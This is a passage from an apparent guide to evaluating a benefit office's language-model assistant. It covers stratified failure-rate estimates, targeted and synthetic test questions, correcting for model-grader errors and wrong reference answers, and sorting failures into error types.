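Each routine question in the test represents 0.4% of the population (80% divided by 200), and each urgent question represents 0.05%. One routine failure therefore adds as much to the estimate as eight urgent ones. The estimate doesn't account for how serious a failure is, so the office should report the 20% failure rate for urgent questions beside the overall 4.9%.

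The margin of error comes from the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. A failure rate p from n random questions has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The office drew its three samples independently, so their variances add up once each has been multiplied by the square of its share:

variance = sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p)/n

- Routine: 0.80² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 200 = 0.0000931
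- Appeals: 0.15² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 100 = 0.0000203
- Urgent: 0.05² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 100 = 0.0000040

The total is 0.0001174. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0108, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.1 percentage points. The office can report a failure rate of 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 7.0%. The approximation is a little rough when a stratum has only six failures, and the estimate applies only while the mix stays 80/15/5.

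Almost four-fifths of the variance comes from the routine questions. Testing another 100 urgent questions would leave the overall margin at 2.1 points, while testing another 200 routine ones would cut it to about 1.6. A simple random sample of 400 would have given about the same overall margin as the office's design. But it would have included only 20 urgent questions, so the margin on the urgent failure rate would have been about 18 points instead of 8.

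### Tests of a single behaviour

Evaluators also write questions to check one behaviour at a time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted this practice from software engineering in CheckList, a method described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers, often generated from a template. The office might ask for the appeal deadline in fifty plain ways. An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the tenant's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test changes a detail that should matter, such as the age of the decision letter. If the letter is a year old instead of a week old, the model should stop saying there is plenty of time to appeal.

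Such tests can expose faults that an ordinary score misses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was right on 91.5% of the validation examples that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a model. Those given all the CheckList tools in the study found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those given none.

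Neither 84.8% nor its opposite, a perfect pass, would give an overall failure rate. Let q be the share of the public's questions that are of the kind tested, f the failure rate on those and g the failure rate on all the others. Then

R = q × f + (1 − q) × g

If a model passes every test, its error rate on the kinds of question the tests cover (f) is probably low, but the tests don't measure its error rate on other questions (g). If the tests cover a tenth of what the public asks, the overall error rate (R) could be anywhere from almost zero to 90%. Even f is uncertain, because template questions are not a random sample of real questions of that kind. A model can also pass the invariance test by giving two tenants the same wrong deadline.

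Paired tests are attractive because they need no reference answers, only a rule about how two outputs should relate. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, now old, using 36 rules. The average failure rate was 18%, and for some rules it reached 80%. Different rules would have given a different average. Terragni's group also checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. In some of the others, the rewording had changed the meaning of the question. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the group's software, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task.

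Even a genuine change in a model's answer may be unrelated to the detail that the evaluator changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They recommend paraphrasing about as much text as the targeted edit alters, then testing whether the targeted edit has a larger effect. With that baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on data from an earlier medical study were statistically significant. Gender bias remained clear, however, when models had to infer people's occupations from their biographies.

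The same problem arises when evaluators add text. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes tests that add one phrase, such as one about the patient's housing or insurance, to an emergency case and compare the urgency ratings. The researchers instructed the model in the prompt to ignore such facts, and turned off random sampling so that chance differences between runs would not affect the result. But almost any extra phrase might change a rating. To isolate the effect of the housing information, one would also test the same case with a clearly irrelevant phrase of similar length in its place.

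For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for help across 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. Anthropic weighted every pair equally but acknowledged that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. The score therefore applies to this set of requests, and the rate in users' own political conversations could be higher or lower.

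Deliberately hard questions have the same limitation. Suppose benefit advisers write 50 awkward questions about couples who have separated but still share a flat, and the model fails 30. Those failures are worth studying, but they don't establish a 60% failure rate on real messages, because the advisers chose the questions for their difficulty. To estimate a rate, the office would have to find out what share of real messages concern such couples and draw a random sample of those messages, which it could then treat as another stratum.

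### Synthetic questions and real ones

An office with no archive of real questions could ask a language model to write test questions from its guidance documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 such synthetic questions with 322 that students wrote in a survey, for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8. The model might write a question about what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student might write "Timetable?". Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the synthetic ones.

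The chatbot has to find the right page before it can answer. The table shows how often that page was among the first five results.

| Search method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, search by meaning | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, search by meaning | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

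Someone who had only the synthetic scores would pick the slowest method and gain nothing for the students. That method's clear lead disappears on the 165 student questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts, but this is too strong, because the scores of 54.5% and 52.7% differ by only three questions (90 and 87). The scores on the student questions are also less impressive than they look, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have matched the best method's 54.5%.

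The table omits the other 157 student questions, 49% of the total, because no single page answered them. They were too vague or needed personal details or live information. The synthetic questions all came from existing pages, so they could not test whether the chatbot knows when to ask for more detail or refer someone to a person. Kucia and Gawlik point out that the survey has its own bias, since people may put less effort into a survey than into a real conversation and so write shorter questions.

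Synthetic queries can also have the opposite effect and make a simple system look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 logged queries from the Danish National Encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size. It reports that the synthetic queries implied that over 90% of searches needed a language model's help, such as rewriting the query, whereas only 27.8% of real ones did. The 90% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. On synthetic keyword queries, the best method with a language model found sources 32.9 percentage points more often than the best plain search. Since methods with a language model found sources for 93% to 95% of synthetic queries, plain search must have found them for about 60%. On real queries the gap was 14.2 points. The synthetic queries therefore did exaggerate the need for help, but probably by much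 less than the contrast between 90% and 27.8% suggests.

Keyword matching suited the short real queries in Denmark, but in Warsaw it helped only with the long synthetic ones. The office therefore can't correct a score on synthetic questions by subtracting a fixed amount for their tidiness. It would need real questions just to learn whether the score was too high or too low.

In both comparisons, the topics differed as well as the wording. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed. It found that 88% of real programming requests gave little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the problems in two popular benchmarks. The researchers then had 381 benchmark problems rewritten to match the real requests. Seven models solved fewer of the rewritten problems, with success rates falling by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, or 6.4 on average. Casual language had little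 effect. Missing information mattered more, and for bug fixes, stating what the program should do raised success by 8 points. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the new versions, and each tested model got only one message, while a real user could have answered a follow-up question.

To test whole conversations, evaluators usually have another language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In a small trial, telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a real customer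 made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall likeness to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that it varied by up to 9 points between models. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A benefit office that relied on simulated users could miss failures that affect some tenants much more than others.

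Synthetic examples are more realistic when the generator starts from real ones. *CASTLE* (2026) reports how far several synthetic sets of search queries were from real users' queries, on a scale where 0 means the two distributions are identical. Three methods of generating queries scored between 9.33 and 12.91. Giving the generator queries from a survey to start from lowered the score to 1.01, and giving it real users' queries lowered it to 0.75. The survey queries themselves scored 0.15, so an office that can run a survey would do better to test on the queries it collects than on imitations of them. For conversations, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing whole sets of simulated and real dialogues on eight features, including length, intent, emotion and errors.

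Synthetic questions are still useful for rules that the public seldom asks about, because a generator can cover every page of the guidance in an afternoon. Kucia and Gawlik suggest adding 50 to 100 real questions before release. That is enough to show whether real messages are shorter or concern other topics, but too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. With 100 random questions and a true failure rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way.

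### Faults in the sample

The questions that are easiest to collect are rarely a random sample. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of machine-learning data, describes TIMIT, a speech collection from the 1980s that became a standard test. Its 630 speakers were mainly employees of Texas Instruments, and 70% were men and 92% were white. Recording more of their colleagues would have narrowed the margin of error without making the result apply to anyone else. The office would make the same mistake if it tested the model on messages that staff had saved for being clear and interesting.

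Repeated questions can make a sample look more informative than it is. If one tenant writes four times about the same dispute, the model will probably get all four messages right or all four wrong. With m messages per person and a correlation of ρ between the results for one person's messages, n messages carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The Warsaw questions came from 89 students, about 3.6 each. If ρ were 0.2, the 322 questions would be worth about 210. Kucia and Gawlik's statistical tests treat them as independent, so their margins are probably too narrow, though not by enough to explain a gap of around 30 points.

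Repeats from different people, however, belong on the list. If a hundred tenants separately ask when their payment will arrive, that question is a hundred times as common as one that a single tenant asks. Deleting the copies would make the result a failure rate per distinct question, which isn't what the public will experience.

Leaving out difficult messages also changes what the rate describes. Suppose the office staff had dropped one message in ten for being too vague to have a reference answer. The 4.9% would then cover only nine-tenths of the population. Over all messages, the estimate could be as low as 4.4%, if the model handled every vague message well, or as high as 14.4%, if it failed on all of them.

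Examples chosen after seeing the outputs are likely to be unrepresentative. A supplier can try the model on a hundred questions and show the office only the ten best answers. Researchers looking for faults have the opposite incentive. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their sentiment table presents a subset of tests with high failure rates. The table is good evidence that those faults exist, but averaging its failure rates would make the models look worse than the full set of tests did.

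An honest reviewer can cause the same bias. If someone at the office rereads the ten failed appeal questions and removes five as unfair, the failure rate on appeals drops from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95), and the weighted rate drops from 4.9% to 4.2%, though the model hasn't changed. Some of the 90 questions the model passed were probably unfair too, but nobody had a reason to look for them. The office can avoid this by writing its rules for excluding questions before the model answers any, and applying them to all 400.

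## Judging whether each output is correct

Experts read 400 answers in the office's test and judged 36 of them to be failures. A different grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output is acceptable) might have judged some of those answers differently, which would have changed the weighted failure rate of 4.9%.

### Ways of grading an output

The simplest grader is a program that passes an output only if it is identical to the reference answer. This method, called exact match, suits questions where only one string can be right, such as the letter of an option in a multiple-choice test. But it rejects correct answers written in any other form, such as "1 month" when the reference is "one month". The program could instead search for the reference anywhere in the output, but then it would pass a wrong answer like "you no longer have one month to appeal".

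Programs that allow for small differences can have the same weakness. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, scores a formula by how much editing it would need to match the reference answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the reference was the equivalent √6P/18. Physicists reviewed 56 PHYBench questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 40 of these cases to the grader, 13 to the question or its reference answer, and 3 to the model.

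If the output is a program, a grader can run it on test inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. This accepts any program that behaves correctly, however its code is written, but it misses faults that none of the inputs trigger. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that EvalPlus, a project that added many generated inputs to a popular coding test, found wrong solutions that had passed on the original inputs. It also reports that many software repairs that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, behave differently from the reference repair. The office's model writes prose, but a program could check any rent or benefit figures in it that the model calculates.

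Judging prose usually requires comparing its meaning with that of a reference answer. Older metrics count the words that the two texts share. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, reports the long-standing complaint that word overlap can miss differences in meaning. For example, "you have to leave your home" and "you do not have to leave your home" share most of their words but mean different things. A person or a language model can compare the meanings, but either may still pass an answer that contains everything in the reference and adds an invented detail, such as a fee, unless the instructions forbid unsupported additions.

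Many questions have several good answers, and for these the office can write a rubric, a list of what an answer must and must not contain. For an appeals question, the rubric might cover whether the answer gives the right deadline, explains where to send the appeal, and avoids telling the tenant to ignore a court letter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier research that found yes-or-no checklists raise agreement. A rubric misses any fault that nobody listed. The office also has to decide which items make the whole answer a failure. Counting a missing address as a failure may produce a much higher failure rate than counting only a wrong deadline.

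Human raters can notice a fault that no one foresaw, so experts are the best choice for a small sample where mistakes have serious consequences. But human raters are slow, and Dhar and colleagues list other problems that researchers have found with them, including differences in expertise, inconsistent criteria and cognitive biases. People are also worse than a few lines of code at some tasks, such as checking a word limit.

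A language model can apply a reference answer or a rubric to thousands of outputs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that five language models released in 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgements. A model grader makes sense when there are too many outputs for experts to read and the office has measured how often the grader is wrong on outputs of the same kind.

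### Criteria that change during grading

Even a careful rubric may need to change once people start grading outputs with it. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners to build checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some wanted new criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted item was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

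Nine people trying out a tool for less than an hour can't show how common or how large such changes are. But the cause seems general, because it's hard to write a rule about a mistake one hasn't imagined. If the office's experts graded all 200 routine answers first and became more lenient as they went, the urgent answers would look better than they are. To avoid this, the experts can settle the rubric by grading a few dozen answers that aren't in the test, then grade the 400 test answers in random order. If they still have to change a rule, they should regrade the earlier answers under the new one.

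### Agreement between raters

Two experts who use the same rubric can still disagree. Suppose each calls 5% of the outputs wrong and they agree on 94% of them. That sounds high, but two people who gave out the same verdicts at random would agree nearly as often. Both would say "acceptable" in 0.95 × 0.95 of cases and "wrong" in 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

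κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

The low value reflects a real problem. The two experts reject the same 2% of outputs, and each rejects another 3% that the other accepts. The failure rate is 2% if both must reject an output and 8% if one rejection is enough. So the office needs a rule for disagreements, such as a decision by a third expert, and should report that rule with the result.

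Kappa depends on how common failures are. If half the outputs were wrong, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88, so kappas from samples with very different failure rates are hard to compare. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two experts who learned last year's rules could have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong about this year's deadline.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the office wants a language model to grade many more answers, staff can check it by having it grade the 400 answers the experts have already judged, without showing it their verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures the grader catches, and specificity is the share of good answers it passes. If it catches 29 of the 36 failures and passes 346 of the 364 good answers, its sensitivity is about 80% and its specificity about 95%. Staff shouldn't use the same 400 answers to improve the grader's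 instructions, or the check will overstate its accuracy. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) advises verifying by hand every label used for such a check.

The grader then judges several thousand new answers to randomly chosen questions. If the true failure rate is R, the share that it flags as failures is

f = sensitivity × R + (1 − specificity) × (1 − R)

With R at 4.9%, it flags 3.9% of all answers correctly and another 4.8% by mistake, or 8.7% in total. More than half of its flags are false alarms. Solving the equation for R gives an estimate that corrects for both kinds of error:

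R = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.087 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 4.9%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models. (They measure accuracy instead of failures, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.)

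The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it. If the grader really passes 93% of good answers instead of 95%, the estimate falls to 2.3%. If it passes 97%, the estimate rises to 7.4%. The office can't rule out either, because testing the grader on 364 good answers leaves a margin of about 2.2 percentage points on the specificity. The sensitivity is far less certain, with a margin of 13 points, but that moves the estimate only between 4.2% and 6.0%. Specificity has the larger effect because there are about 19 good answers for every bad one, so a slight change in the false alarm rate adds or removes many flags.

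By the formula of Lee and colleagues, even if the grader judged a million answers, uncertainty about its accuracy would leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the failure rate. The experts' 400 verdicts alone gave a margin of 2.1 points. When failures are rare, a grader with this correction can therefore give a less precise estimate than the expert verdicts that the office used to check it.

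*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares several methods, including PPI++. PPI++ makes better use of the same data. It starts from the failure rate the experts found and adjusts it according to whether the grader flags a larger share of the new answers than of the ones the experts judged. With a simple random sample of 400 expert verdicts and the grader described here, it could narrow the margin from 2.1 points to about 1.7.

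Without correction, the grader's errors would also distort comparisons between kinds of question. If its accuracy were the same for all three kinds, it would report a failure rate of 7.3% for routine questions instead of 3%, and 12.5% for appeals instead of 10%. For urgent questions it would report the true 20%, because its misses and false alarms would cancel out. The office would conclude that urgent questions fail almost three times as often as routine ones, when they actually fail nearly seven times as often.

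A grader's accuracy also depends on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler had the language model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions by two other models. He measured its quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on the answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. Using one accuracy check for both models can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that makes the result look conclusive. If the office's engineer trains a new version, the experts have to judge some of its answers too.

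### Current evidence on model graders

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the judgments of 21 language models with existing labels. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot replies, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which reply is objectively correct, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The office's questions are more like JudgeBench's, so a good grader could do well on them. However, a high rank on one test is weak evidence of a high rank on the other. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

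The same paper equates 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48 and attributes the gap to chance agreement of about a third, but 85% agreement with that much chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The percentages exclude pairs that people called ties, and the kappas probably include them. Anyone comparing the two measures should therefore check that they cover the same outputs.

Repeating a grader's judgements doesn't reveal its biases. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. But when each pair of replies appeared in both orders, its split between the reply shown first and the one shown second was 19 percentage points away from even.

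This position bias has nearly disappeared from newer models. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many verdicts changed when they swapped the answers, beyond those that changed when they repeated the question. The figure was at most 6 in 100 for the five models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older models. But padding an answer or rewriting it in an emotional tone still lowered the newer models' average accuracy on maths and science questions from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of this drop may be sound judgement. Both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was only clearer, so an emotional rewrite may have removed some of its advantage.

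Studies of how length affects a grader's verdict have had different results, which may be because they varied length in different ways. Norman and colleagues used replies whose length varied naturally and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. Two other studies added text on purpose. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five newer models marked down the padded answers, while in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred the expanded answers and Claude preferred the shorter ones. The office has to test its own grader, because Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers and the office's grader judges one answer at a time. It can do this by padding some answers that the experts passed and seeing whether the verdicts change.

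Taking a majority vote among several models removes fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If three graders misapply the appeal rules in the same way, they will agree on the wrong grade. The grader should also not be the model under test. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models grading answers about images tend to favour their own answers.

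### Wrong reference answers

A perfect grader still gives wrong verdicts if the reference answers are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and each one selected for human review was checked by five people. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a dataset were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. At an error rate of 3.3%, a faultless model would appear to fail 3.3% of the time, two-thirds of the rate that the office measured.

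Harder tests have had much higher error rates. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined two tests in which a system turns a question into a database query. It found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one and 62.8% in the other, counting ambiguous questions as well as wrong reference queries. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists in many subjects. It confirmed 668 as written, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

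Whether corrections change the ranking of models depends on the test:

| Who corrected what | Effect on scores | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues: ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections | Large models lost more than small ones on the corrected images | None |
| Jin and Zhu: 100 database questions, 16 systems | From 7% lower to 31% higher, relative to the old score | Up to nine places, with the seventh system moving to first |
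| Zhai and colleagues: Humanity's Last Exam, seven models | 8 to 12 points higher | None on the full test |
| Ansari and colleagues: six physics tests, three models | 4 to 82 points higher | Changed on two of the six |

Correcting the labels thus changes scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports the same for a set of difficult images, where the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90 (1 means the same order). Errors that affect all models about equally don't change the order. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that if the best systems are within a point of each other, a few per cent of wrong labels can decide which comes first. The office needs the failure rate itself, so stable rankings offer it little reassurance.

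In four of the six physics audits, experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and then excluded the faulty ones. The experts could therefore remove unfair failures but not find wrong answers that the grader had passed. This also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over the other two models, whose unfair failures were not reviewed in the same way. In both tests where the order changed, GPT-5.6-Sol moved into first place. Even so, faulty grading and reference answers clearly caused most of the low scores. On CMT-Benchmark, where experts checked every question, GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

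For the office, the more dangerous error is a wrong reference answer that matches the model's mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits tests in which a system applies written rules to a case, and describes errors that rerunning the reference program doesn't reveal because both runs share them. If the office's experts misread a rule when they wrote the 5,000 training pairs, they'll probably misread it again when they write the reference answers. If they do, the test will count the mistake the model learned from them as correct.

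*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looked for such errors by using the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. The office has only one model to test, but it can have an expert cite the rule behind each reference answer. The expert may then notice that a rule has changed. The mathematicians in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out how they reached each answer, and several found mistakes in their own questions by doing so.

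### Reasoning and repeated answers

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a model that says 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is correct, but the same reasoning would make 3.2 greater than 3.75. The office's model might tell everyone that they have one month to appeal. That would be right whenever the limit is one month, so a test with few exceptions would hardly reveal the fault. Graders who compare only final answers can't detect wrong reasoning behind a right answer. Zhai and colleagues note that, for the same reason, errors confined to the reference explanations in Humanity's Last Exam don't affect scores.

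A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so two tenants who ask the same question may get different answers. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of the 116 corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It got 78.7% of the attempts right, and it answered 91.4% of the questions correctly at least once, so at least 20 questions must have received both right and wrong answers.

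The office tested one answer per question. Its 4.9% is still a fair estimate, because it averages over the random choices as well as the questions. But the office can't tell whether the model always fails on a few questions or sometimes fails on many. Collecting k answers to each of n questions would help to separate the two. For a simple random sample, the variance of the estimated failure rate is then

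variance = (V + W/k) / n

where V is the variance of the failure rate from one question to another, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. More answers per question reduce only the second part, while more questions reduce both. If experts have time to judge another 400 answers and the office wants a more precise overall rate, they should judge answers to new questions.

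Repeated answers are more useful for finding a rare, dangerous error. If the model gives a harmful reply to a certain eviction question one time in ten, an engineer who checks a single answer will miss the problem 90% of the time, but checking 30 answers reduces that to 4%. The engineer should generate the answers with the settings the public will get, since turning off randomness would hide the variation the test is meant to find.

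## Finding patterns in the model's errors

The 36 failures in the office's test give a failure rate, but engineers can't tell from the rate what to change. For that, someone has to find out what went wrong in each failed answer and which faults recur. Developers call this error analysis.

### From notes to failure types

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) borrow a procedure from the social sciences. A person who knows the subject reads a set of outputs and writes a free-form note about anything wrong with each one. This step is called open coding because the reader has no fixed list of categories to choose from. Axial coding then groups similar notes into failure types. The reader counts the failures of each type and reads more outputs to check whether the types still fit.

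An expert's notes on the office's failures might include "says one month, letter gives 14 days", "says there's plenty of time, hearing is on Friday" and "quotes last year's rent limit". The first two would go under the error type "wrong deadline" and the third under "outdated rule".

*Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, estimates that reading 100 outputs takes about an hour. That is 36 seconds each, too little time for a benefits expert to check an answer against the rules. The notes also recommend error types that a reader can mark yes or no, because grades from 1 to 5 are harder to define.

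Before sorting the errors, the reader should confirm that each case is a failure. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a manual check of 81 held-out cases to which a model grader had given low scores. Many of the answers differed from the reference answer only in wording or level of detail. Such false failures are less likely in the office's test because experts judged its 400 answers.

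Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first error in each output, since an early error can cause later ones. If the model mistakes an eviction notice for a rent increase, it may also give the wrong deadline, form and address, and counting these as four separate errors would exaggerate the problem. However, the counts leave out later errors with separate causes, so an answer may still be wrong after the engineer fixes the error that was noted.

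The first visible fault may not be where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that carry out long tasks in many steps, argues that the usual labels record a symptom rather than the point where the error entered. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

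Next, a second expert sorts the failures using only the written definitions of the types, without seeing the first expert's choices. Low agreement is common here. *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), by Atla, a company that sells software for this work, reports an experiment on about 50 failed agent runs. Annotators agreed well on where the errors were (0.865 on a scale like Cohen's kappa) but hardly at all on which type from a fixed list each error belonged to (0.094). Their free-form notes were much more alike, and sorting those notes into types afterwards gave an agreement of 0.759. This is a good reason to write the notes before choosing the types.

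Error types can also overlap. If a deadline changed in April and the model gives the old one, the answer contains both a wrong deadline and an outdated rule. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) sorted 1,546 wrong answers to maths problems, from twelve models in eleven languages, and half of them showed evidence of more than one type. The sorting program checked for each type in turn and stopped at the first match. Depending only on the order of the checks, between 26.4% and 76.4% of the failures were classed as "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it.

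The office therefore needs a written rule for errors that fit more than one category. For example, it could label every incorrect deadline "wrong deadline", whatever the reason, and use "outdated rule" only for other errors that were once correct.

### Which type to fix first

The two experts settle their disagreements and sort the 36 failures as follows.

| Failure type | Routine (200 tested) | Appeals (100 tested) | Urgent (100 tested) | Failures in the test | Share of the public's questions |
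|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 0 | 3 | 14 | 17 | 1.15% |
| Outdated rule | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 2.70% |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.05% |
| All | 6 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 4.90% |

Wrong deadlines lead by 17 to 11 in the test, but most of them come from urgent questions, which the office deliberately oversampled. The last column weights each kind of question by its share of what the public asks:

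wrong deadline = (0.80 × 0/200) + (0.15 × 3/100) + (0.05 × 14/100) = 0.0115

outdated rule = (0.80 × 5/200) + (0.15 × 4/100) + (0.05 × 2/100) = 0.0270

In 10,000 questions from the public, the office should expect about 115 wrong deadlines and 270 outdated rules. However, outdated rules may not be the more common error. The difference is 1.55 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9, so chance could account for it. Most of the estimate for outdated rules comes from five routine answers. With one such answer instead of five, the estimate would have been 1.1%, slightly below the estimate for deadlines.

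Accounting for severity can reverse the order again. A tenant who hears last year's rent limit may misjudge their budget slightly, while a tenant who misses a court date may lose their home. Outdated rules are 2.3 times as common (2.70 divided by 1.15), so wrong deadlines do more total harm if they are, on average, more than 2.3 times as harmful. If the experts judge them ten times as harmful, the totals are 11.5 for deadlines and 2.7 for outdated rules. A single factor for each type is crude, because some outdated rules are serious errors, such as one that leads someone to believe they can't claim at all. The experts would do better to rate the harm of each answer separately.

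*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) found a similar conflict between frequency and severity in AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. Parliamentary transcripts produced the fewest failures of any meeting type but the highest share of severe ones, 32% to 42% depending on the assistant. The choice of what to fix should depend on the total number of severe failures, which may not have been highest for parliamentary transcripts.

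User ratings are an inexpensive but imperfect measure of how severe an error is. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected 194 rated conversations, with an average rating of 4.54 where readers found no failure and 3.02 where they found one. But some users complained of dull or generic replies in which readers found no failure, and others only partly noticed the errors they received. A tenant who gets a wrong deadline in a confident, polite answer may give it the top rating and learn of the mistake weeks later.

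The office should also consider how much each repair could lower the overall failure rate. Removing every outdated rule would lower it from 4.9% to 2.2% at best, and removing every wrong deadline would lower it to 3.75%. Updating a table of rent limits may take only an afternoon, and if so, the office might do it first even if wrong deadlines matter more.

### When to stop reading

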